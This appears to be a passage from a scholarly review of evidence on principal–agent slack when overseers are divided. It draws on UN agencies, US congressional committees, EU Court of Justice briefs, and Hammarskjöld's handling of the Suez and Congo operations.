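The study also does not test division among the principals. The closest measure is its item on voting rules, which scores an organization 1 if votes are weighted, so that a few large members can decide, 0.5 if it needs an ordinary majority, and 0 if it needs consensus. This item measures how hard it would be for members to act together if they disagreed, but not whether they disagree.

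### Inferring slack from punishment

Heldt, Mello and colleagues (2022), in *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?*, tried to measure slack itself. They looked at how governments had responded, since outsiders can rarely observe slack directly. They read 23 reports by the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, which reviews how UN bodies are run, and searched for four signs: governments had hired an outside evaluator, set up a monitoring committee, cut the budget or cut the staff. A body scored 0 for slack if it had none of these signs, 0.3 for one, 0.7 for two and 1 for three or more, with extra weight for signs that a report discussed at length.

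They then applied qualitative comparative analysis, a method for studying groups of cases too small for ordinary statistics. Researchers use it to find combinations of factors that reliably go with an outcome, rather than to estimate each factor's average effect. They score every case from 0 to 1 on each factor. A case's score for a combination is the lowest of its scores for the parts, so a body that scores 0.7 for staffing rules and 1 for outside access scores 0.7 for the combination. If the cases' scores for slack are generally at least as high as their scores for the combination, researchers treat that combination as sufficient for slack. They may find several such combinations, since organizations can reach the same result in different ways.

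Heldt and colleagues found two combinations of conditions among the sixteen UN bodies they studied. Both include staffing rules that favour the secretariat, such as hiring career professionals instead of officials on loan from governments. In one, outside groups such as charities and companies also have wide access to the organization. In the other, the mandate is vague and the organization's leaders have delegated many decisions to its subunits, which makes it easier to shift blame. *Regaining control of errant agents?*, a 2017 article by Heldt, similarly argues that states find it harder to restore control over a fragmented organization, such as the WHO with its regional structure.

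The method can't establish much with only seventeen cases, because four factors, each either present or absent, can combine in sixteen ways. The seventeen include the World Tourism Organization twice, before and after a reorganization. Disagreement among member states isn't one of the four factors, so the study doesn't test whether such disagreement leads to slack.

Its measure would also be a poor choice for such a test. If an agency ignores its instructions and its board is too divided to respond, the agency scores 0 as long as no evaluator arrives and nobody cuts the budget. An agency that has done everything its members asked gets the same score. The measure can therefore miss the very cases in which deadlock has protected the staff.

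Budget cuts can also suggest slack where there is none, especially when a government acts alone. Heldt and colleagues acknowledge that budgets may fall for reasons unrelated to slack, but one of their examples shows how easily the two are confused. In 2011 UNESCO, the UN's cultural and educational agency, admitted Palestine as a member. The United States saw this as the secretariat pursuing its own policy and withheld its contributions. But UNESCO's executive board had approved the admission, with support from Russia and from African and Arab states. The staff were therefore not slacking, because they were carrying out a decision of their collective principal, even though its largest contributor objected.

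The UN Conference on Trade and Development received the highest possible score for slack, and the reason seems to be inattention by member states. The inspectors reported mismanagement and said the secretariat had gained considerable leverage because member states were uninterested and out of touch with it. Heldt and colleagues also counted a fall in voluntary contributions to the agency, from $36.8 million in 2007 to $30.7 million in 2010, as a sign of slack.

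## Surveys and experiments with officials who have several overseers

Some researchers have asked officials whose wishes they follow, because inspection reports and budgets show little about this. For *Influencing the Bureaucracy*, Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2014) surveyed American federal executives, whose agencies answer to both the president and several congressional committees.

Every federal agency has at least four congressional committees above it, because each chamber has one that writes the laws the agency works under and another that handles its funding. Many agencies have more. The 9/11 Commission urged the House and the Senate to choose one committee each to oversee homeland security. Congress did not, and in 2010 the Department of Homeland Security had 108 committees and subcommittees over it.

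Congress itself has had trouble keeping track of which committees oversee which agencies. In the early 1990s a joint committee ran three separate analyses to find out, one of them a telephone survey of agency staff. It considered redrawing the committees' boundaries to match the executive branch but decided against it.

### More committees, less congressional influence

Clinton and colleagues approached 6,690 administrators and programme managers, and 2,225 of them, in 128 agencies, answered at least part of the survey. The questions covered 2007 and 2008, when Democrats controlled Congress and George W. Bush, a Republican, was president. Respondents rated how much influence various groups had over their agency's policy decisions. The researchers subtracted each respondent's rating of the congressional committees from his or her rating of the White House, giving a score between −4 (Congress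 dominates) and +4 (the White House dominates).

The executives also estimated how many committees actively oversaw their agency, choosing from six ranges between "0" and "9+". The most common answer was three to four, but at Homeland Security the average was close to seven or eight. The Homeland Security average is far below 108, but the question left out subcommittees, and each executive may deal with only some of the committees.

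The White House had more influence relative to Congress in agencies overseen by more committees. Across 95 agencies, each step up the scale for the number of committees, such as from "1–2" to "3–4", was associated with a 0.22-point increase in the president's relative influence, nearly a third of a standard deviation. The margin of error is about as large as the effect. Going from no committees to nine or more would increase the president's relative influence by about one point in total. For example, Congress's influence would drop from "a good bit" to "some" if the president's stayed at "a good bit".

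Agencies overseen by many committees may differ from others in ways that would produce the same pattern. They may do too many unrelated jobs for Congress to follow, or they may handle matters the president cares about. The relationship remained when Clinton and colleagues controlled for the number of policy areas an agency worked in, whether it carried out one of Bush's priorities, its ideology, its legal form, and its shares of political appointees and field staff.

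They also compared executives within the same agency. At the Defense Department, those in politically prominent offices such as the Missile Defense Agency reported seven to eight committees on average, while those in quieter ones such as the Defense Logistics Agency reported three to four. Colleagues share a department and a legal status, so neither can explain differences between them. The effect shrank to between 0.07 and 0.09 points per step but didn't disappear. This comparison also has a weakness, because missile defence probably attracts more attention than logistics from both the White House and Congress.

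Causation could also run the other way, with more committees getting involved because the president was gaining influence. Clinton and colleagues think this is unlikely, because each chamber's rules fix committee jurisdictions in the short run and because executives who said the White House was becoming more involved did not report being overseen by more committees.

These results don't show that the agencies were free of political control, because the survey only compared the influence of Congress with that of the president. An agency overseen by nine committees may have been under firmer control from the White House. A president can act alone, through appointments or budget proposals, while Congress usually has to coordinate a response. An international organization with a divided board may have no equivalent of a president, in which case the influence its board loses could go to the staff,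 but the American evidence doesn't show whether it would.

The study offers some evidence that the number of overseers matters more than their disagreement. For 30 agencies, the researchers could place the committees and the agency's career staff on the same left–right scale. Executives named between 3 committees (at the National Labor Relations Board) and 21 (at the Department of Agriculture). In 25 of the 30 agencies, at least one committee was to the left of the staff and at least one to the right, so a move in either direction would probably have met opposition. The number of committees still had a detectable effect on Congress's relative influence, but the spread of their views did not. This fits Gailmard's model of free-riding better than deadlock. But the committees disagreed in nearly every case, which left few united groups for comparison, and Clinton and colleagues call the evidence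 weak.

In an earlier working paper, Selin (2013) put more weight on the agencies' own workload, and found that agencies with several missions put the president's demands ahead of Congress's. Selin argued that the committee system makes it hard for Congress to give these agencies coherent direction. In the joint article, however, the number of policy areas made no clear difference to the president's relative influence, so the number of committees may be what matters.

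### A survey that asked about autonomy

The most direct survey evidence for the central claim comes from the American states. In *When does the multiple principals hypothesis hold?*, Palus and Yackee (2022) measured how far apart legislators, governors and courts were on a left–right scale, and used surveys of state agency leaders at two points in time to measure their agencies' autonomy in making policy. Agencies whose overseers were further apart had more autonomy, but only where one party controlled the state government.

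This result fits poorly with the voting models, in which distance protects an agency regardless of party. In those models, divided government should, if anything, help the agency, because it gives a veto to politicians who disagree a great deal. One possible explanation is that rival parties watch more closely. A governor and a legislature from the same party may prefer to keep their quarrels over an agency quiet, whereas an opposition legislature has good reason to look for a scandal in the governor's departments. Governments on the UN Security Council often resemble rival parties more than factions of one party, so we should be cautious about expecting their quarrels to give an agent more autonomy.

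### Agencies that recruit more overseers

Agencies can sometimes influence which overseers they face. When two American agencies issue a regulation jointly, a bill to overturn it will probably go to the committees that oversee either of them. Napolio (2025), in *Executive Policymaking Coalitions, Veto Activation, and Collective Action Problems*, argues that agencies issue joint regulations partly to protect their policies from Congress.

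Suppose an agency wants a policy of 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and its two committees prefer 3 and 6. Either committee can block a bill to overturn the policy, so any policy between 3 and 6 is safe, and the agency settles for 6. It then makes a joint rule with a partner agency whose committees prefer 4 and 8. A bill to overturn that rule needs the approval of all four committees, so the safe range now runs from 3 to 8, and the agency can set policy at 8 if the partner agrees. The partner also gains some room, because its safe range used to start at 4 and now starts at 3. If its committees had preferred 4 and 5, only the partner would have gained. Having more committees also gives each one more opportunity to leave investigating to the others.

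Napolio tested this on 496 pairs of federal agencies from 1995 to 2018. In an average year, about 11 percent of pairs issued a joint rule. Pairs overseen by different committees were about four to eight percentage points more likely to do so than pairs overseen by the same ones. If agencies worked together only because they dealt with similar subjects, one would expect pairs with the same committees to issue joint rules more often. Pairs were also two to four percentage points more likely to issue a joint rule when it would widen the safe range for both agencies rather than just one. This second result is more convincing because it comes from following the same pairs as the membership of their committees changed.

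In 2010, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Transportation jointly issued limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles. A few years later, the two committees overseeing the EPA had come to disagree so much that working with Transportation would no longer have given the agency more room to set policy. That year, the EPA issued stricter limits alone.

Napolio infers agencies' motives from when they worked together, not from what officials said they were trying to do. Legal obligation explains little of the pattern, since only five of a random sample of 100 joint rules rested on laws that required agencies to coordinate. But the results were much weaker when Napolio looked only at the majority party's members on each committee, so the theory depends on committees having some independence from party leaders.

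It is less clear that the tactic works. An earlier draft, Napolio's *Executive Coalitions and Congress*, describes a water-pollution rule that the EPA and the Army Corps of Engineers issued in 2015. A bill to block it went to four House committees, and a similar bill went to two Senate committees, only one of which held hearings. Neither bill passed its chamber. Napolio also points out that Congress has overturned only one of about 3,200 joint rules under the Congressional Review Act, which lets it cancel new regulations. But Congress rarely cancels any regulation. The one joint rule was 4.5 percent of all cancellations, so joint rules were safer than others only if they made up more than 4.5 percent of all rules.

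If Napolio is right, a researcher who finds that agencies with many overseers have more freedom may have cause and effect backwards. Ambitious agencies may have recruited the extra overseers themselves, much as the staff of a UN agency can look for another donor. However, the agencies Napolio studied were protecting decisions they already had the power to make, which is a smaller achievement than gaining new powers.

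### One agent, two paymasters

Experimenters can assign overseers at random, which removes many of these doubts. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen 2019) reviews 266 experiments. But few experiments test autonomy itself. The laboratory games below measure what an agent earns and which policy it picks, and the choice experiments measure whose demands officials put first. None of them tests whether divided overseers can stop an agent that has taken on a new task.

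In a common-agency game, several players each offer an agent money to choose the option they prefer. Economists have often assumed that the players' offers reflect how much they value every option, including compromises. Kirchsteiger and Prat (1999), in *Common Agency and Computational Complexity*, proposed a simpler theory that each player offers money for at most one option. They ran an experiment in which the two theories predicted different outcomes. The agent chose the option predicted by the simpler theory in 65 percent of the matches and the one predicted by the standard theory in less than 5 percent.

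An invented example shows why this could matter to an agent. One government values a strict policy at 10 and a lenient one at nothing, and a second government has the opposite preferences. Both value a compromise at 8, and the agent cares only about money. If the governments' offers reflect all their preferences, the agent chooses the compromise and each government pays it 2. If each government bids only for its favourite policy, they can raise the agent's earnings from 4 to 10. The winning government then pays as much as its policy is worth to it, and neither government pays for the compromise that would have suited both. Although the agent profits from the conflict, it is autonomous only in an odd sense, because it is still selling its decision to a principal.

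In *Horizontal and Vertical Conflict*, Galiani, Long and colleagues (2016) directly varied the conflict between principals. Ninety students at Xiamen University in China played 16 paid rounds in groups of three, with two as principals and one as the agent. The agent chose a tax rate of 25, 50 or 75 percent to pay for a public good, and each principal could offer the agent a payment for each rate. Principals with equal incomes wanted the same rate, but when one was richer, that principal wanted a lower rate than the other.

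| Inequality between the principals | Predicted payment to the agent | Actual average payment | Average tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.56 | 48% |
| Moderate | 0.27 | 0.59 | 50% |
| Extreme | 1.33 | 0.78 | 48% |

The agent earned more when the principals were further apart, though the rise from no inequality to moderate inequality was too small to be statistically significant. Even principals who agreed completely paid the agent 0.56 points on average to do what it would have done anyway. Confusion may explain some of this, because players who showed in a quiz that they understood the rules behaved more as the theory predicts. The stakes were also low, at ten US cents a point.

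The tax rate hardly changed. In effect, the agent chose a compromise between its principals and collected more from them for doing so. But this doesn't show that conflict leaves policy unaffected, because the agent always had the average income, which made 50 percent both its preferred rate and the natural compromise. To test whether conflict lets an agent pull policy towards its own preferences, an experimenter would have to give it preferences that differ from the compromise.

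Galiani and colleagues found a similar pattern in an election game in which voters jointly chose between two candidates. The winner kept more of the tax money for personal gain when the voters' incomes were unequal. But other models predict the reverse. If rivals must spend money on influence whether or not they get their way, a large gap between them discourages the weaker one, and the total they spend falls. Galiani and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested this prediction.

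### Which demand comes first

Students playing for small sums may behave differently from working officials, whose overseers can affect their careers. *Conflictual accountability* (Schillemans, Overman and Fawcett, 2021) reports that agency heads in seven countries regard conflicting demands for accountability as a major challenge. To learn how officials choose between such demands, Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen (2022), in *Management of Multiple Accountabilities Through Setting Priorities*, ran a conjoint experiment with civil servants in Britain and the Netherlands. Such experiments offer people made-up options with varying features to measure how much each feature affects their choices. Here the options were "accountability forums", which are bodies an official has to answer to. Not all of them would count as principals.

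The threat of a sanction consistently had the most influence on which forum the civil servants put first when demands competed. A forum's expertise and the official's relationship with it also mattered, but their effects depended much more on the context.

Officials are likely to give priority to an overseer who can cut funds or dismiss people without others' agreement, since a deadlocked board can't punish them. The American president has powers of this kind, which may be why the White House gained influence when Congress split its oversight among many committees.

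Officials who can't satisfy everybody may also put off the decision. In *Dissecting multiple accountabilities*, Aleksovska and Schillemans (2022) gave 270 Dutch regulators realistic descriptions of a work situation, varying the number of forums and whether their demands conflicted. Both factors affected how likely the regulators were to seek help and to procrastinate, but conflicting demands had the stronger effect. In the survey of American executives, the number of committees mattered, but disagreement among them had no detectable effect. The results are compatible because free-riding depends on what overseers do, while the Dutch experiment looked at how officials react to demands. Delay can be a form of slack, but it is closer to shirking than to expansion.

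An overseer that cannot punish may still have some influence. Schillemans and Aleksovska (2025), in *Making nonpunitive accountability matter*, studied 761 decisions by administrative leaders in Denmark in situations without sanctions. A combination of external incentives and the leaders' relationships with those they answered to best explained the decisions. A government that has lost every vote on a board may therefore still be able to sway its staff, if the staff value that government's goodwill.

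## Court records: how the risk of being overruled affects European judges

Governments can file written briefs when a case raises a question of EU law, and they often use them to tell the Court of Justice of the European Union how they think it should rule. Researchers have compared these briefs with the Court's decisions on thousands of legal questions, which shows fairly directly whether the Court, as an agent, does what its principals ask. The member governments are a collective principal because they appoint the judges but can reverse the Court only by acting together.

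How the governments can reverse a ruling depends on whether the Court was interpreting an ordinary EU law or a treaty. They can replace an ordinary law, but the Commission has to draft the new one and the Council of Ministers, where the governments vote, has to pass it, usually together with the European Parliament. The Council often decides by qualified majority, which in 2001 meant 62 of 87 weighted votes, so any three of the four largest countries could block a change. To reverse a ruling on a treaty, the governments have to amend the treaty, which requires all of them to agree.

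In *The Institutional Foundations of Intergovernmentalism and Supranationalism in the European Union*, Tsebelis and Garrett (2001) predict that the Court will have more freedom when its rulings are harder to reverse. They apply the reasoning of the voting models to a Court that wants more European integration than any of the governments do.

Tsebelis and Garrett use this to explain the Court's history. Until 1987 the Council in practice needed unanimity and passed few laws, and the Court drove integration by interpreting the founding treaty. The move to qualified majorities then made it easier to overrule the Court on ordinary laws, but not on treaties. During the 1990s the Parliament became the Council's equal in much lawmaking. Because a new law then needed the consent of both, Tsebelis and Garrett expected the Court's freedom to grow again, unless the two bodies came to want the same things.

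The Court's most famous rulings fit this account. In the early 1960s, it held in *Van Gend en Loos* that people can rely on European law directly in national courts, and in *Costa v ENEL* that European law takes precedence over national law. Both rulings greatly enlarged the Court's role, and any single government that liked them could have blocked a treaty amendment to reverse them.

But the Court's power might have grown regardless of the voting rules. Alec Stone Sweet and Wayne Sandholtz had argued that growing cross-border trade creates demand for common rules, which then lead to more rules. Tsebelis and Garrett found this too vague. In their reply, *A Comment on Tsebelis and Garrett*, Stone Sweet and Sandholtz complained that the article misrepresented rival research and overlooked points of agreement. The two explanations seem compatible, since trade could explain why cases kept reaching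 the Court while the voting rules could explain why governments let the results stand. Three historical periods aren't enough to separate the two effects, because trade was growing while the rules changed.

### What the briefs predict

In *Judicial Behavior under Political Constraints*, Carrubba, Gabel and Hankla (2008) looked instead at individual rulings on some 3,176 legal questions. They distinguished the threat of override from the threat of noncompliance, in which a government ignores a ruling. Noncompliance requires no votes, and it is still a problem. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest* (2026) includes a December 2025 judgment in a case that the Commission brought against Poland concerning national review of whether the Court had exceeded its powers.

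For each question, Carrubba and colleagues added up the briefs on each side, weighting each by the government's votes in the Council. Under the 2001 weights, a plaintiff backed by France (ten votes) and Ireland (three) and opposed by Portugal (five) would be eight votes ahead.

The further ahead the plaintiff was, the more likely it was to win. This held even when no government was a party, so nobody who could defy the Court stood to lose. Carrubba and colleagues attribute that result to the threat of override. The link was generally stronger when a government was a party. They attribute this to noncompliance, since a losing government has more reason to obey if other governments want the ruling enforced. According to Monotonous Menagerie's notes on the article (2011), noncompliance had the greater effect on rulings overall.

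That is awkward for the central claim, because division among governments makes a ruling harder to reverse but easier to disobey. Suppose the Court rules against France and the other governments are evenly split. They can't pass a law to reverse the ruling, but they also won't put much pressure on France to obey it. The Court can then rule as it likes but may be unable to secure compliance, much like UNSCOM in 1998.

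Carrubba and colleagues expected the Court to worry less about noncompliance when a national court had asked it for an interpretation, perhaps because the losing government would then have to defy its own judges too. Their results did not support this prediction. The estimated effect was in the opposite direction, but it was too imprecise to be conclusive.

### Deference or a good legal argument?

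If eight governments file briefs saying that a Belgian tax breaks EU law and the Court agrees, the judges may have feared an override. They may also share the governments' views about taxes. Or the tax may plainly be illegal, and the governments and the judges both read the law correctly. Carrubba and colleagues recognized this last possibility, which would produce a correlation between briefs and rulings even if the Court ignored politics.

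Some of their evidence helps with this problem. When the Commission took a government to court, briefs supporting the Commission made a ruling against that government more likely, but briefs supporting the government had no detectable effect. If briefs were only a sign of legal merit, we would expect both kinds to matter. The threat of noncompliance explains the difference better, because a government can defy the Court without help, while the Court needs allies to enforce its ruling. (Judges might also discount a brief from a government that defends its neighbour because it has the same illegal law.)

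No such difference helps separate fear of an override from legal persuasion. In cases that came from national courts and had no government as a party, briefs on the two sides had effects of about the same size, which is what we would expect whether judges feared an override or found the legal arguments persuasive. The evidence is therefore weakest on override, the threat that matters most for the idea that deadlock protects an agent.

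Stone Sweet and Brunell (2012), in *The European Court of Justice, State Noncompliance, and the Politics of Override*, object that overrides are too rare for judges to fear them. They argue that the Court tends to adopt the legal position most governments hold, which they call "majoritarian activism" in their longer paper, *How the European Legal System Works* (2012).

Carrubba and colleagues answered that a lack of overrides doesn't show a lack of credible threats. König and Eschenwecker (2025), in *The European Court of Justice and legal European integration*, explain that if the Court can tell which rulings would provoke an override, it will avoid them, and overrides will be rare. This is a fair reply, but it means that counting overrides can't settle the dispute, since they would be just as rare if governments were too divided to threaten the Court. There would be better evidence of a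 credible threat if briefs mattered more where a qualified majority could reverse the Court than where reversal required unanimity, because the quality of a legal argument doesn't depend on the voting rule.

Majoritarian activism would be an odd kind of autonomy, because the Court would do something the governments never agreed to and still please most of them. Suppose ten of fifteen governments want a common rule on pensions but don't have enough votes to pass it, and the Court then finds the rule in an existing law. The Court has expanded its role, and the voting rule protects it because the other five governments can't get the ruling reversed. A researcher who compared the ruling with the average government's wishes would conclude that the Court was an obedient agent.

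### Judges who have to guess

Unlike the simplest models, Olof Larsson and Daniel Naurin's 2016 article *Judicial Independence and Political Uncertainty* does not assume that judges know what every government wants. Judges who aren't sure how governments will react have reason to heed any warning, even if an override is unlikely. They will also sometimes give way when they don't need to, and sometimes provoke a reaction they didn't expect. The threat of override therefore influences judges, but governments can't use it to control them precisely.

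Larsson and Naurin also used governments' briefs, and concluded that researchers had underestimated the threat of override. According to König and Eschenwecker, Larsson and Naurin found that governments supporting the Court influenced it more than governments opposing it. This makes sense if the Court wants enough governments on its side to block a new law, which doesn't require a majority.

The article is part of Larsson's thesis, *Minoritarian Activism*. The thesis describes governments as often divided between social and liberal market economies, and finds that backlashes against the Court happen when governments are united enough. If so, their divisions have protected the Court from at least some reversals.

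König and Eschenwecker's own study gives much less support to the idea that governments constrain the Court. It covers 3,931 legal questions from 1,837 cases that national courts referred to the Court between 1995 and 2011. Governments advise the Court in such cases, but the Commission also files an opinion in nearly all of them, and an Advocate General, an independent legal adviser attached to the Court, often recommends a ruling. Earlier studies had mostly treated the advice of the Commission and the Advocate General as a control variable, while König and Eschenwecker compared its influence with that of the governments.

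They sorted rulings into those that preserved national sovereignty, those that favoured more integration and those that did not clearly do either. Their statistical model then gave the most likely ruling on each question.

| Advice from the Commission and the Advocate General | Most likely ruling |
|---|---|
| Both favour integration | Integration on every question |
| Only one takes a clear side, for integration | Integration on almost every question |
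| They take opposite sides | Integration on about two-thirds |
| Neither takes a clear side | No clear direction on almost every question |
| Only one takes a clear side, for sovereignty | Sovereignty on about two-thirds |
| Both favour sovereignty | Sovereignty on every question |

Governments' briefs made little difference to most of these predictions. König and Eschenwecker calculated the effect of a sharp shift in governments' opinion towards sovereignty, roughly equal to the combined weight of two large and two medium-sized countries. When both advisers favoured integration, the shift changed nothing. When neither took a clear side, it changed the most likely ruling on about 10 percent of questions. Governments had more influence when the advisers disagreed or when only one of them argued for sovereignty. When only one did, the shift raised the share of questions on which the Court would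 probably preserve sovereignty from about two-thirds to nearly all.

The study also found that the Court followed joint advice to preserve national sovereignty just as readily as joint advice to limit it, and leaned towards integration mainly when the advice was weak or contradictory. This suggests that the Court did not always want more integration than governments did, so it may not have used all its freedom. The Commission also argued on both sides, for limiting national sovereignty in 28 percent of cases and for preserving it in 21 percent.

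Governments may still have more influence than these results suggest, because König and Eschenwecker measure only the direct effect of governments' briefs. The Commission may soften its opinion when it expects governments to object, and the Court then appears to be following the Commission even though governments influenced the opinion. Cheruvu and Krehbiel (2022) found that hostile briefs also make it more likely that a larger panel of judges will hear a case. König and Eschenwecker hold panel size constant, so their estimate excludes any influence that works through it.

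All these studies also rely on the positions governments state in their briefs, but governments mostly stay silent. In König and Eschenwecker's data, no government took a clear position on 32 percent of questions, and only one did on another 28 percent. When there is only one brief, it typically comes from the country where the case began. Judges can't learn much from one brief about whether a qualified majority would vote to reverse them.

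According to König and Eschenwecker's review of other recent work, the Court also gives fuller legal reasons when it departs from governments' positions. It is less inclined to leave a question to the national court when more governments take part in the case. The first finding suggests that the Court sometimes tries to persuade governments it has disappointed, which it would have little reason to do if their opinions didn't matter.

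### Agents or trustees?

Stone Sweet and Brunell also think that principal–agent theory is the wrong way to understand the Court. They call it a trustee, a body with the power to decide how far its own authority extends. Governments have good reason to want such a court, because each worries that the others will break their promises, and judges who took orders from governments could not be relied on to enforce them. On this view, the Court is independent because governments deliberately gave it discretion, and it would be independent even if they agreed about everything.

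The terms of the judges' appointment give this argument some support, because governments can't remove a judge for an unwelcome ruling. The six-year terms are renewable, but Tsebelis and Garrett doubt that the risk of not being reappointed constrains judges much. However, Cheruvu's studies from 2024 and 2025 find that judges respond more to briefs from the government that appointed them, especially when preparing the case is their responsibility. That would be surprising if judges were trustees of all the member states. One government can have this kind of influence without winning a vote, as the United States did when it used UNSCOM's inspections for its own spying.

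A pure trustee would rule the same way whether governments were united or divided, while an ordinary agent would be bolder when they were divided. König and Eschenwecker found that briefs had a small effect, which looks more like the behaviour of a trustee, but the backlashes Larsson describes show that independent judges can still lose if enough governments turn against them. The court probably began with so much freedom because the founding governments wanted it to be credible, and it may have kept that freedom partly because their successors disagree with one another.

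Most democracies promise their judges independence, but some legislatures are more divided than others, so national courts offer another way to tell the two accounts apart. Boston, in *Political competition and judicial independence*, finds that courts are more independent in practice in democracies where more parties divide the legislature. In Boston's model, competition for seats makes it harder for legislators to enact their programmes, whatever their chances of losing office. The finding suggests that a divided legislature adds to the independence the constitution promises. But countries with many parties may also differ in other ways that help judges, and a court that governments find hard to control may still be deciding only the questions they were willing to leave to it.

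## Case histories of organizations that expanded while governments disagreed

The history of a single organization can sometimes show what comparisons of many courts can't, because votes and minutes often record who objected to a new role and what became of the objection. Four questions help to decide whether a case supports the central claim about divided overseers:

1. Did the principals disagree about what the agent was doing?
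2. Did some of them try to stop it?
3. Did the attempt fail because of the disagreement?
4. Who started the expansion, the agent or a group of principals?

A case fully supports the claim that disagreement among principals gives an agent autonomy only if the agent started an expansion and some principals tried to stop it but failed because others disagreed with them. If they failed because hardly any other principals took their side, the agent was doing what a large majority wanted. Cases chosen because the organization grew can't show how often disagreement leads to growth. That would require also studying organizations that didn't grow, including those that governments closed despite their disagreements.

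### A force for Suez

In October 1956 Israel attacked Egypt by arrangement with Britain and France, which then bombed Egypt and landed troops near the Suez Canal. The United States asked the UN Security Council to call for an Israeli withdrawal, but Britain and France vetoed the resolution. Under a procedure the General Assembly had adopted in 1950, the matter then went to the Assembly, where each member has one vote and none has a veto.

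Lester Pearson, Canada's foreign minister, proposed an international force to supervise a ceasefire. On 4 November the General Assembly gave the Secretary-General, the Swedish diplomat Dag Hammarskjöld, 48 hours to plan one. Two days later he set out its principles: no troops would come from the Security Council's permanent members, the force would enter Egypt only with Egypt's consent, and it would not try to change the military balance. UN Peacekeeping's history of the force records that the Assembly approved the plan by 64 votes to none, with 12 abstentions. The Assembly also let Hammarskjöld issue whatever instructions the force needed, after consulting a committee of seven countries.

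The UN had never had a peacekeeping force before, so this was a large expansion. The deadlock in the Council stopped it from acting, and most of the world's governments acted through the Assembly instead. The deadlock did not protect anything Hammarskjöld was already doing. A minister of a member state had proposed the force, and Britain and France voted for the final plan because they had wanted an international force. The Soviet Union argued that the arrangement broke the UN Charter, but it abstained in the hope of keeping the attack on Egypt from spreading. Hammarskjöld gained a lot of discretion because he wrote the principles that the Assembly adopted, but he didn't have to defeat an attempt to stop him.

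### A vague mandate in the Congo

Hammarskjöld had more to do with starting the UN operation in the Congo. The country became independent from Belgium on 30 June 1960, and within days its army mutinied, Belgian troops intervened and the province of Katanga declared its secession. The president, Joseph Kasa-Vubu, and the prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, asked the UN for military help. *Questions Relating to the Situation in the Republic of the Congo (Leopoldville)*, a chapter of the UN's yearbook for 1960, reports that Hammarskjöld called the Security Council together on his own authority and recommended sending troops, and that the Council agreed that night by eight votes to none. In a message of 19 July, which Rognoni quotes in a paper on the crisis, Hammarskjöld predicted that the operation would go "far beyond Suez story in all directions".

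The Security Council had told Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld to take "the necessary steps" to provide military assistance until the Congo's own forces could do their job. It had not said whether UN troops should help the government retake Katanga. Its members could agree on such wording partly because each could read it differently. On 9 August 1960 they voted, with nobody against, that UN troops must enter Katanga but must not take sides in any internal conflict. Britain said it had voted yes on the understanding that the Belgian withdrawal would take account of law and order. The Soviet Union said it had voted yes so that the Belgians would leave immediately and unconditionally, and UN troops would enter Katanga regardless of any obstacles.

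Hammarskjöld then interpreted the wording himself, informing the central government and Katanga's leaders that UN troops would not help the central authorities subdue the province or fly their officials there against the provincial government's wishes. He would not negotiate over this interpretation, but anyone could contest it in the Council. Lumumba did, and on 21 August Hammarskjöld told the Council that it did not need to confirm his interpretation, although members who disagreed could propose another.

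This was a shrewd use of the default outcome, because Hammarskjöld's opponents needed the votes to reject his interpretation. Council decisions then required seven of eleven votes and no veto from a permanent member. The Soviet Union and Poland argued that the interpretation had no legal force until the Council approved it, which would have required Hammarskjöld to win the vote instead.

Hammarskjöld's success in August owed little to deadlock, though. The Soviet Union proposed that a group of government representatives supervise the operation with him, but did not ask for a vote because the proposal lacked majority support. Several other members had said they completely agreed with his interpretation. He also set up and chaired an advisory committee of fifteen countries, which gave him some influence over who advised him.

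### September and December 1960

On 5 September Kasa-Vubu dismissed Lumumba, and Lumumba announced that Kasa-Vubu was no longer president. That night UN officials closed the main airports to all but UN planes, and the next day they closed the radio station in the capital. They said this would keep the peace, but it hurt Lumumba more, because he needed planes to bring in loyal troops, while Kasa-Vubu could broadcast from across the river in Brazzaville. No government had ordered the closures, which lasted about a week.

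The Soviet Union accused Hammarskjöld of siding with the colonial powers and tried to end the interference. The Council's resolutions that autumn and winter did not all fail for the same reason, although the votes look like a deadlock.

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September: end UN interference and remove the force's commanders (Soviet Union) | 2 | 7 | 2 | Outvoted |
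| September: continue the operation and send military aid only through the UN (Ceylon and Tunisia) | 8 | 2 | 1 | Soviet veto |
| December: protect human rights and let the Red Cross visit prisoners (four countries, including the United States) | 7 | 3 | 1 | Soviet veto |
| December: free Lumumba and disarm his captors (Soviet Union) | 2 | 8 | 1 | Outvoted |

In September the Soviet Union needed seven votes to pass a resolution overruling Hammarskjöld and got two. A Western government would probably have vetoed the resolution if five more members had supported it. The only veto cast was the Soviet Union's, against a resolution supporting Hammarskjöld, and it did him little harm because his July mandate had no end date. The United States then moved the dispute to the General Assembly, which asked him to continue "vigorous action" by 70 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. The number of his supporters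 therefore protected Hammarskjöld more than the voting rules did, although the rules would have helped him if he had had less support.

By December the disagreement had deepened. Colonel Joseph Mobutu's soldiers had arrested Lumumba, and six countries, including Indonesia, Morocco and Yugoslavia, said they would withdraw their soldiers from the UN force because they disliked how it was applying its mandate. The Assembly could not agree on new instructions either. Hammarskjöld's response suggests that deadlock alone does not lead agents to widen their role. He said that the force had no authority to free Lumumba or disarm Mobutu's army, asked the Council to state clearly if it wanted more, and even suggested that government representatives might share responsibility for interpreting the mandate.

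He may have wanted to avoid a war with Mobutu, whatever the governments thought. But he also warned that the operation could not go on if troop withdrawals and a lack of money kept weakening it. Unlike a court, a military force needs its principals to keep supplying troops and money, and divided principals can stop doing so one at a time.

A firing squad in Katanga shot Lumumba in January 1961. Time's *United Nations New Orders* reported that in February the Soviet delegate pressed the Council to remove Hammarskjöld and end the operation within a month, and lost. The Council instead authorized UN troops to use force, as a last resort, to prevent civil war. According to the United Nations yearbook for 1961, it also urged the evacuation of foreign mercenaries and the reorganization of Congolese army units. This was probably the largest single increase in the operation's powers, and it came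 from the operation's principals. The Council approved it by nine votes to none, with France and the Soviet Union abstaining.

### Opponents who did not need a majority

The Soviet Union had also attacked the office itself. In September 1960 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed replacing the Secretary-General with three people, representing the Western, communist and neutral countries. The three would presumably have needed to agree before acting, so the principals' disagreements would have carried over into the agent. The change required an amendment to the Charter, which any permanent member of the Council could block. This rule gave Hammarskjöld's office firm protection, although India and other neutral governments disliked the plan too.

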